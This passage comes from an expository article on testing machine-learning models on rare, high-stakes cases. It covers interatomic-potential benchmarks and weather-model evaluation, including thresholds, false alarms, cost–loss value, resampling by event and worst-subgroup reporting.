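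| Potential | Average force error (meV per ångström) | Average time before breakdown (picoseconds) | Error in diffusion coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | Too unstable to measure |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | Too unstable to measure |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 (no breakdown) | 0.18 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.04 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 (no breakdown) | 2.23 |

GemNet-T had the smallest force error, but its simulations usually broke down after a twentieth of the planned time. DeepPot-SE's force error was eight times as large, yet it gave the best diffusion coefficient. Stability alone was not enough either, because SphereNet's simulations never broke down but gave an almost completely wrong diffusion coefficient.

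The breakdowns began when small local errors pushed atoms into arrangements unlike the training data. The potential could then predict extreme forces, which made the next arrangement even less like the training data. Nine times as much training data did not make GemNet-T or DimeNet stable on water, and smaller time steps did not help GemNet-T.

The lithium conductor was an exception to this mismatch. Most of the potentials finished the simulation, and those with smaller force errors generally predicted diffusion better. Atoms in this solid move more slowly than those in a liquid, and the simulations lasted only 50 picoseconds.

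### Why general-purpose potentials were too soft

Fu and colleagues trained their potentials for one substance at a time, whereas general-purpose potentials cover most of the periodic table. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) found a different fault in three early general-purpose potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, which systematically underestimated energies and forces away from equilibrium. They call this softening, because the simulated materials resist disturbance too weakly.

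Deng and colleagues found that machine-learned potentials tended to underestimate the energies of 147 surfaces and more than 100 crystal defects. The highest vibration frequency was also too low for over 90% of the 229 compounds tested. On 470 paths of magnesium ions through crystals, the potentials mostly underestimated the energy barriers, with average errors from 0.30 eV for MACE-MP-0 to 0.49 eV for M3GNet.

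To measure the effect more generally, they took 1,000 compounds that were not in the training data and sampled ten high-energy arrangements of each from a simulation at 1,000 kelvin. For each compound, they fitted a line to the predicted forces plotted against the DFT forces. A slope of 1 means no systematic error. Each of the three potentials had a slope below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds.

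CHGNet had a slope of 0.86 on one lithium compound. If the model underestimated a barrier of 0.5 eV in the same proportion, its predicted jump rate at room temperature would be about 15 times too high.

The training data came mostly from DFT calculations that moved atoms towards their resting positions, so the data contained few large forces. The smoothing in weather models has a different cause, which is averaging over uncertain outcomes. An arrangement of atoms has one DFT energy, which a potential could learn from better data.

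Because much of the error was systematic, Deng and colleagues could correct part of it by multiplying all of CHGNet's energies for the lithium compound by a single number, fitted to one high-energy arrangement. This removed most of the softening, raising the slope from 0.86 to 0.97, but left most of the average force error, which fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström. Retraining the whole potential with ten arrangements reduced the force error to 0.125. They tested both fixes on further arrangements from a simulation of the same compound, so a user would need new DFT calculations for each new material.

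### Vibrations and heat conduction

Developers now test more than energies and forces. A crystal's vibration frequencies depend on how sharply the energy curves around the atoms' resting positions. Its heat conduction also depends on how the vibrations disturb one another, so it is sensitive to finer details of the energy. *Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Phonons* (Loew, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested potentials against about 10,000 DFT vibration calculations. Some predicted the vibrations accurately, while others did poorly despite excellent energies and forces near equilibrium.

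*Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives results for potentials of different sizes and training sets. The heat conduction error in the table is a unit-free score over 103 compounds, and lower is better. The last column measures softening as the average ratio of predicted to DFT force in high-energy arrangements.

| Potential | Training structures | Stability energy error (meV per atom) | Heat conduction error | Predicted force as a share of DFT force |
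|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro, large | 1.6 million | 44.3 | 0.486 | 92.8% |
| Allegro, small | 113 million | 32.9 | 0.673 | 95.3% |
| NequIP, large | 1.6 million | 42.7 | 0.368 | 96.7% |
| NequIP, small | 113 million | 45.9 | 0.855 | 86.1% |
| NequIP, extra large | 113 million | 19.7 | 0.129 | 97.9% |

Softening has almost disappeared in the best of these potentials. More data alone did not remove it, since the small NequIP was trained on about 70 times as many structures as the large one but was much softer. The small Allegro potential was better than the large one at predicting the energies that determine stability but worse at predicting heat conduction, which shows why separate tests are useful.

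Other comparisons confirm the progress on heat conduction. In *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025), the typical error over 103 crystals falls from 0.62 watts per metre-kelvin for an early version of MACE-MP-0 to 0.17 for UMA-M, a later potential. *A Comprehensive Assessment and Benchmark Study of Large Atomistic Foundation Models* (Anam, Aghoghovbia and colleagues, 2025) tested potentials on 2,429 crystals. The best potentials were trained on OMat24, a collection of about 118 million structures that includes deliberately displaced atoms and simulations at up to 3,000 kelvin.

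### Migration barriers in newer potentials

Two recent studies differ on how much barrier predictions have improved. In *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?*, Guo, Gui and Wang (2026) tested predictions for 44 jumps of lithium and sodium ions in well-known battery materials. Bheemaguli and colleagues tested predictions for 574 paths through a much wider range of materials.

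| Potential | Average barrier error, Guo and colleagues (eV) | Average barrier error, Bheemaguli and colleagues (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| CHGNet | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| MACE, trained near equilibrium | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| SevenNet, trained on broader data | about 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Orb-v3 | about 0.1 | 0.34 |

Guo and colleagues calculated all their reference barriers with settings that match the common training data. Bheemaguli and colleagues took theirs from published studies, which may explain part of the larger errors. In 153 of their systems, Orb-v3 failed to settle the starting or final positions of the atoms, and they kept those results. Orb-v3's average error was still 0.20 eV after excluding errors above 1 eV.

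The more favourable study is also biased, because Guo and colleagues left failed calculations out of the averages. In these calculations, the forces became unstable or the supposed peak lay below the start or end of the path. M3GNet failed on eight of the 44 jumps, while most potentials trained on broader data failed on one or none. The average errors do not reflect this improvement in reliability.

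Training data had a large effect on error in the study. MACE's error fell from 0.31 to 0.09 eV when it was trained on OMat24 instead of near-equilibrium structures. MatterSim uses the same network design as M3GNet but was trained on about 17 million structures at a wide range of temperatures and pressures. Its error was 0.13 eV, compared with 0.64 eV for M3GNet.

Bheemaguli and colleagues found less bias in the newer potentials. M3GNet underestimated 78% of the barriers and CHGNet 73%, while SevenNet and Orb-v3 overestimated slightly more than half. MACE-MP-0 also showed little bias, although Deng and colleagues had found it too soft on magnesium paths. The bias may therefore depend on the materials and the version of the potential.

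High barriers remain difficult to predict accurately. In the highest seventh, from about 1.3 to 2.5 eV, Orb-v3 was within 0.1 eV of the reference for only 21% of paths, and the other potentials did worse. In the lowest seventh, every potential was that accurate for more than half of the paths. Someone searching for fast conductors can tolerate large errors on high barriers if the potential still predicts that they are high. With a cutoff of 0.5 eV, Orb-v3 classified 85% of paths correctly and MACE-MP-0 79%, although MACE-MP-0 had the smaller average error.

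Ranking good conductors against one another is harder. Guo and colleagues simulated solid battery electrolytes at 800 and 1,200 kelvin for 50 picoseconds. Most of the newer potentials predicted, to within a factor of two, how far the ions spread. But none reliably ranked the materials by the effective barriers calculated from the simulations.

Some of that failure could be noise. Liu and colleagues note that random errors of 20% to 30% are possible even in fairly long simulations, and with only two temperatures, a 25% error in one diffusion coefficient shifts the effective barrier by about 0.05 eV.

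### Whole simulations against DFT

In *Dyna-Mat*, Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues (2026) ran 15 general-purpose potentials on 17 materials and compared the results with DFT simulations at 293 to 1,500 kelvin. The median force error fell from 0.166 eV per ångström in the oldest group of potentials to 0.054 in the newest. Potentials with smaller force errors also tended to reproduce the arrangement and vibrations of the atoms better. The mismatch that Fu and colleagues found in 2022 has therefore shrunk, at least on average across these materials. Gawkowski and colleagues caution that the correlation may arise simply because newer potentials are better at everything.

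Averages can hide failures such as UMA-M's on an alloy of platinum and cobalt. UMA-M, one of the newest potentials, had an error of 21.5% in the arrangement of the atoms, compared with 12.2% for the much older MACE-MP-0. Its pressure was also very inaccurate. The researchers had fixed the size of the simulated crystal at the experimental value, which was far from the size at which UMA-M's energy was lowest. When they first used a smaller version of UMA to set the size, that version gave reasonable pressures. A user could avoid the failure this way, but only after checking the pressure.

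Pressure errors in general did not fall steadily from older to newer potentials, and they correlated poorly with force errors. Gawkowski and colleagues suspect that the DFT calculations in large training sets were too coarse to give accurate stresses.

The benchmark is a weak test of rare events because it has only one DFT simulation per material, each lasting about 20 picoseconds. Even at 1,000 kelvin, an atom facing an energy barrier of 0.59 eV would jump only about once every 100 picoseconds.

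### Heating, compression and reactions

*MLIP Arena* (2025) describes harsher tests. In one, the simulation heats random mixtures of materials from 300 to 3,000 kelvin over ten picoseconds. In another, the pressure also rises to 500 gigapascals, more than at the centre of the Earth. Orb-v2 and many earlier potentials could not sustain the highest pressures. Some potentials have "holes" at short distances, where atoms that should repel each other strongly do not.

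The success criterion is lenient, since a step counts as valid if the atoms still exist and have a finite energy. A crystal that melted when it should have stayed solid would pass. A slow potential can run out of computing time without breaking down, so *Atoms that Matter* (2026) reports such runs separately from physical failures. For large biological molecules, *MLIPAudit* (2025) uses simulations of 100,000 steps at 300 kelvin and checks for temperature spikes and hydrogen atoms that drift away.

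Another *MLIP Arena* test simulates hydrogen burning in oxygen for a nanosecond, which requires many bonds to break and form. The potentials' performance on these reactions did not correlate with their accuracy on bulk crystals. Several potentials that rank highly on Matbench Discovery also did poorly on isolated pairs of atoms, perhaps because the errors from many pairs cancel out in a crystal.

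A potential can fail suddenly outside its training data, for example when a material is compressed. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared five published potentials trained on the same dataset. At 25 gigapascals, they agreed to within 0.012 eV per atom. At 150 gigapascals, their errors ranged from 0.4 to 5 eV per atom. De Breuck and colleagues then trained their own potential, Tuga-FF, on data from ordinary and high pressures. Its error was 0.014 eV per atom at ordinary pressure and 0.021 eV per atom at 150 gigapascals.

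## How to test a model on rare, costly cases

A test for rare, costly cases should start from the decision that depends on the model. An evaluator could then proceed in this order:

1. Write down which events count, the thresholds that define them, and how much a miss costs compared with an alarm.
2. Score every case in the test period, including those where nothing happened.
3. Report misses, false alarms and the size of errors separately.
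4. Group the results by how far each case is from the training data.
5. Check the predictions against measurements that played no part in training.
6. Report the worst subgroup next to the average.
7. Run the model live, alongside the existing method, before relying on it.

Every step has weaknesses, and the small number of independent events limits them all.

### Events and thresholds chosen in advance

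An evaluator who tries enough thresholds can often find one at which their preferred model wins. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models at ten thresholds, using a 5% significance test each time. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 40%. Neighbouring thresholds give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

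In *TailWeather*, Liu, Boy and Makkonen (2026) give an example of a threshold chosen after the fact. Their dataset labels unusually hot, cold, wet, windy and dry weather over land in ERA5 from 1981 to January 2023. For each hazard, they looked for the threshold that made the labels best match EM-DAT, an international catalogue of disasters. For heat, it was roughly the most extreme 1% of values, much stricter than the 10% in their standard definition. They chose it on the same data they used to measure the match, and they warn that it describes only that sample.

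A fixed list of events leaves less room for such choices. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) provides one for 2020 to 2024. Its *Case Studies* page lists 46 heatwaves, 14 freezes, 98 tropical cyclones, 56 atmospheric rivers and 115 outbreaks of severe thunderstorms. A heatwave needs at least three consecutive days above the 85th percentile for the place and time of year, so most of the heatwaves are much milder than a record one.

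The list also has gaps, because McGovern and colleagues found many of the events outside the United States through news reports, published studies and collaborators. Such sources cover more events in places where people document disasters well. Liu and colleagues found that on 39% of the world's land, EM-DAT had fewer than five days of recorded impacts between 1996 and 2023 for each of the five hazards they studied. For four of those hazards, unusual weather was at least about as common in poorly covered areas as elsewhere.

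### Cases where nothing happened

Testing only on disasters would recreate the forecaster's dilemma, since a model that always predicted a heatwave would score well. McGovern and colleagues therefore added ordinary days. For temperature, these are periods of at least five days when temperatures across a region of more than 200,000 square kilometres stay between the 16th and 84th percentiles. For thunderstorms, they are days in the United States and Canada with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports.

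On the ordinary days, all the AI models had smaller temperature errors than HRES. But in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, ECMWF's AIFS was the only AI model that beat HRES on the peak temperature at every lead time. No AI model beat HRES on the highest overnight low, which matters because people need cool nights to recover. On the quiet thunderstorm days, the AI models generally predicted too much risk.

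However, these ordinary days are probably too easy. A two-day hot spell belongs to neither set, yet models are most likely to raise false alarms on near misses like this. The benchmark also has no ordinary days for cyclones or atmospheric rivers. The evaluators chose how many ordinary days to include, so the share of alarms that are false in the benchmark can differ greatly from the share in daily use. Scoring every day of a year avoids these problems, but a single year may contain few extremes.

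### Misses, false alarms and the size of errors

Evaluators often combine misses and false alarms in the critical success index,

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

On the heat records of 2022, HRES would score 0.27 and Aurora 0.24. These scores are similar even though HRES raised about nine times as many false alarms as Aurora, and Aurora missed about 50% more records than HRES.

Liu and colleagues used the index to test six forecasting systems against their labels. Three leading systems predicted temperature to within about 1 °C a day ahead, but their CSI for heatwaves stayed below 0.5 at every lead time. All six systems were worst at detecting extreme wind. They tended to miss extreme temperatures and to forecast extreme wind too often. Earlier studies found that AI models forecast too few wind records, but this test used a lower threshold, the windiest 2% of days. A model's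 bias at one threshold may therefore not hold at another.

Error size should be reported separately from the detection of extremes, because one can improve while the other gets worse. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to correct FourCastNet's forecasts, giving extra weight to the days and places with the most extreme weather. The correction reduced the RMSE for wind by 30% to 55% seven days ahead, so an evaluator who looked only at RMSE would have adopted it. But it worsened the detection of extremes for every hazard, lead time and test year.

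A model that detects rare weather well may still miss harmful weather. For extreme wind, the six systems ranked differently on detecting the labelled days than on capturing recorded wind disasters. The ranking is uncertain because some systems had forecasts only for 2020 and others only for 2022. A difference is still plausible because damage also depends on who and what is exposed. Even at the strictest heat threshold, fewer than 1% of the labelled place-and-day combinations overlapped a recorded heat disaster, although this was nine times the usual rate.

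Capture rates can also mislead, because a disaster that covers a large area for many days gives a model many chances to match it by luck. When Liu and colleagues compared their own heat labels with the catalogue, the labels captured 31% of disasters in the smallest quarter by area and 86% in the largest.

### The cost–loss rule and relative economic value

The cost–loss rule turns misses and alarms into a decision. Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L if the event happens. If the probability of the event is p, going without protection has an expected loss of pL, so the user should pay for protection whenever

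p > C / L.

If opening cooling centres costs a city a twentieth of the loss they prevent, the city should open them whenever the chance of a heatwave is above 5%. Price and colleagues consider cost-to-loss ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 typical for severe weather.

If a user acts on every alarm, the total expense is

E = (hits + false alarms) × C + misses × L.

Relative economic value compares this with the expense without a forecast and with a perfect one:

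value = (E_none − E_forecast) / (E_none − E_perfect).

Without a forecast, the user can only protect every day or never, and E_none is the cost of the cheaper option. The value is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that saves nothing.

Suppose an event happens on 10 days out of 100. A model raises 15 alarms, of which 8 are correct, and misses the other 2 events. The table gives the total expense as a multiple of the cost of protecting once.

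| Loss from an unprotected event | Never protect | Always protect | Follow the model | Perfect forecast | Value of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 100 | 18 | 10 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 500 | 100 | 115 | 10 | −0.17 |

The same forecasts help the user in the middle row but leave the other two worse off than having no forecast. When the loss is small, the false alarms cost more than the model saves. When the loss is very large, the two misses cost more than the user saves by not protecting every day, so the user should protect every day. In general, such a forecast has value only if C/L is between the share of days without an alarm on which the event happens (here 0.02) and the share of alarms that are correct (here 0.53).

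An ensemble can serve more users than a single forecast because each user can choose the probability at which to act. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast of unusually warm weather one day ahead had value for cost–loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56, while the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.71. But users with the most to lose relative to the cost of protection may still get little help. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), models provided little or no value for rain and wind extremes at ratios below 0.01.

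Published values can also be too high. Price and colleagues calculated the value at every probability threshold and reported the highest, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) does the same for extreme rain. Users have to choose their threshold before the event, so they may get less value.

### Which model to follow on record heat

The October study by Biegert and colleagues counted misses and false alarms on record heat, so the cost–loss rule can be applied to its results. Per 100 records, HRES gave 152 alarms and missed 47 records, while Aurora gave 38 alarms and missed 73. If acting on an alarm prevents the whole loss, a user who follows HRES instead of Aurora takes 114 more protective actions and prevents 26 more losses. HRES is then the better guide once a miss costs more than about 4.3 times as much as acting on an alarm.

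The table shows the total expense per 100 records, again in multiples of the cost of protecting once.

| Guide | Each miss costs 2 | Each miss costs 5 | Each miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 246 | 387 | 1,090 |
| GraphCast | 200 | 410 | 1,459 |
| Pangu-Weather | 200 | 445 | 1,669 |
| Aurora | 184 | 404 | 1,501 |
| Never protect | 200 | 500 | 2,000 |

The earlier comparison of misses with false alarms gave a break-even point of 3.3, but it ignored the cost of acting on correct alarms. A user who follows HRES also pays for protection on the extra records it catches, which raises the break-even point by one. The same calculation gives about 3.1 for cold records and about 3.0 for wind records.

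Protection rarely prevents all the damage. If it prevented only half, the break-even point for heat would double to about 8.7. The calculation also treats a record broken by a tenth of a degree the same as one broken by five degrees, and it combines lead times from one to ten days. A user who needs three days' notice should repeat it with the figures for that lead time. Like the earlier comparison, the calculation assumes that users accept the forecast temperature without adjusting it.

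### How many independent events the test contains

A test with no failures can still leave a high failure rate possible. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent events is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With no failures in 28 events, the failure rate could still be about 10%. Lowering the upper bound on that rate to 1% would require 299 events without a failure.

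At their deepest threshold for heat, Van Velthoven and colleagues had 28 cases, each a single grid cell at a single time. If those 28 had come from just four heatwaves, and the model either caught or missed each heatwave as a whole, the upper bound would be about 53%. Real cases usually fall somewhere between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

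where m is the number of cases per event and r is the correlation between cases in the same event. With seven cases per heatwave and a correlation of 0.5, the 28 cases are worth about seven, and the bound is about 35%.

Even a benchmark designed for extremes can be small by this measure. If a model passed all 46 heatwaves in Extreme Weather Bench, its failure rate on similar heatwaves could still be as high as about 6%. If it also passed all 14 freezes, its failure rate on similar freezes could be as high as 19%.

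When there are some failures, or when the result is an average error, evaluators can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole events:

1. Assign every grid cell and time to an event, such as a heatwave.
2. Draw as many events as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Keep all the cases from each drawn event, with both models' forecasts for them.
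4. Recalculate the result, such as the difference in miss rates.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose a test set has 28 cases, seven from each of four heatwaves, and a model misses all seven in one heatwave and catches the rest. Its miss rate is 25%. If the cases were independent, the usual 95% margin would be about plus or minus 16 percentage points. Resampling whole heatwaves instead gives a range from 0% to 75%.

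This method needs more than a handful of events to be reliable. It also cannot replace the upper bound when there are no failures, because every resample would also have none. It assumes the events are independent, but one persistent weather pattern can cause two heatwaves in the same summer.

For scores that cover every day, evaluators can resample blocks of time. Price and colleagues averaged each forecast's scores over the globe, then resampled blocks of successive forecasts 10,000 times, keeping GenCast and IFS-ENS paired. Blocks need to be longer than the events they contain. Liu and colleagues used 15-day blocks and warn that these may be too short for droughts. Biegert and colleagues instead assumed that scores were independent when they calculated confidence intervals for the October study, and they say that allowing for dependence would probably widen the intervals.

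### Distance from the training data

Grouping results by distance from the training data can reveal a weakness that the average hides, as the similarity bands did for protein models. Weather researchers have no agreed measure of this distance. A value beyond the local record can still resemble weather elsewhere in the training data. The models' training periods also ended in different years, 2018 for GenCast-mini and 2021 for WeatherNext 2, so the same temperature could appear in one model's training data but not the other's.

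The most direct test is to withhold known extremes from training, as Sun and colleagues did with tropical cyclones. But the result applies to the retrained model, which may differ from the one in use, and most users cannot afford to retrain a large model.

Later models may also train on the test cases. McGovern and colleagues chose 2020 to 2024 because global AI models often do not train on those years, but they acknowledge that some recent models train on all of ERA5. The version of WeatherNext 2 that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested had trained on data through 2021, which includes the Pacific Northwest heatwave. Evaluators can add new events each year and report results separately for events that occurred after a model's training data ended, although this leaves fewer events for testing the newest models.

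### Independent measurements

ERA5 and the HRES analysis can differ on whether a record occurred, and AI models are often trained on one or both. McGovern and colleagues therefore check forecasts of heatwaves and freezes against weather stations where there are enough of them, cyclones against an archive of storm tracks, and thunderstorms against reports of hail and tornadoes. They still use ERA5 for atmospheric rivers, because good radar measurements of rain are publicly available on a large scale only in the United States.

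Measurements can also be wrong or incomplete, because stations break down or stand in unsuitable places, and people report only the hail they see. A missing report does not prove there was no hail, so McGovern and colleagues use individual reports to count hits and misses, but not false alarms. To estimate false alarms, they first turn the reports into a smooth map of where severe weather was likely.

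The amount of reporting also affects which days enter the test. In Australia, two reports of hail or tornadoes are enough for a day to count as severe. A day with severe weather only in Canada needs at least ten hail reports and one tornado report to count. A difference in a model's score between the two countries could therefore come from the reporting.

### The worst subgroup beside the average

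*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) shows how an average can hide failures on a high-risk subgroup. It examines a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But 80% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the usual treatment. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, so the model did worse on the untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

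Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unrecognised subgroups hidden stratification, and they tried three ways of finding them. Experts can label subgroups in advance, but they may not think of the important one. Experts can also look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how a radiologist found the problem with chest drains, but they may overlook very rare groups. The third way is to have a computer sort the cases into clusters and compare the clusters' error rates. This separated many of the X-rays with drains from those without, but it did not find the known subgroups in a set of bone X-rays.

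Developers can also train a model to do well on its worst group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes GroupDRO as the standard method. Instead of the average loss, it minimises

max over groups g of E[loss | g],

the average loss in whichever group is currently worst. This usually requires someone to define the groups first. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that sorting cases by recorded attributes misses failures caused by properties of the image that nobody recorded. Clustering can miss them too, because networks learn to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the task.

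Location provides ready-made groups for testing weather models. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) divided the errors of six AI models by territory, world region, national income, and land or water. On all four attributes, every model was more accurate for some groups than for others. *SAFE* measures fairness by the largest difference in RMSE between any two groups and by the variance of the groups' RMSEs.

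A large difference in a model's scores between groups is not necessarily the model's fault, because the weather is harder to predict in some places than in others. Comparing the model with a baseline in each group would help to separate the model's faults from the difficulty of the forecast. A developer could also reduce the difference by making the model worse on its best group, so the worst group's score is more informative than the difference.

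The worst group's result can also be bad luck, especially when there are many small groups. Suppose a model has a true miss rate of 10% in each of 20 regions, and each region has 30 independent events. There is a 78% chance that at least one region will show a miss rate of 20% or more. An evaluator should report the number of events in each group and test the worst group again on new data.

### Live trials

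A live trial tests a model on events that have not happened yet, so developers cannot tune the model to them and its training data cannot include them. The model also has to work with the data available at the time. Price and colleagues started GenCast from ERA5 in their tests and noted that a version for daily use would need training on ECMWF's operational data.

Evaluators should run the existing method alongside the new one so that they can compare both on the same events. They should save every forecast when it is issued, including those for days without an extreme event. McGovern and colleagues plan a real-time web interface for Extreme Weather Bench, which could make such comparisons easier.

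The main weakness is the time needed to collect enough cases. A service that faces two independent extreme events a year would need 14 years to collect 28, and its developers would probably replace the model long before then. A one-season trial can reveal frequent false alarms or problems with the input data, but evidence on the rarest events will still have to come mostly from past cases and from tests that withhold known extremes.
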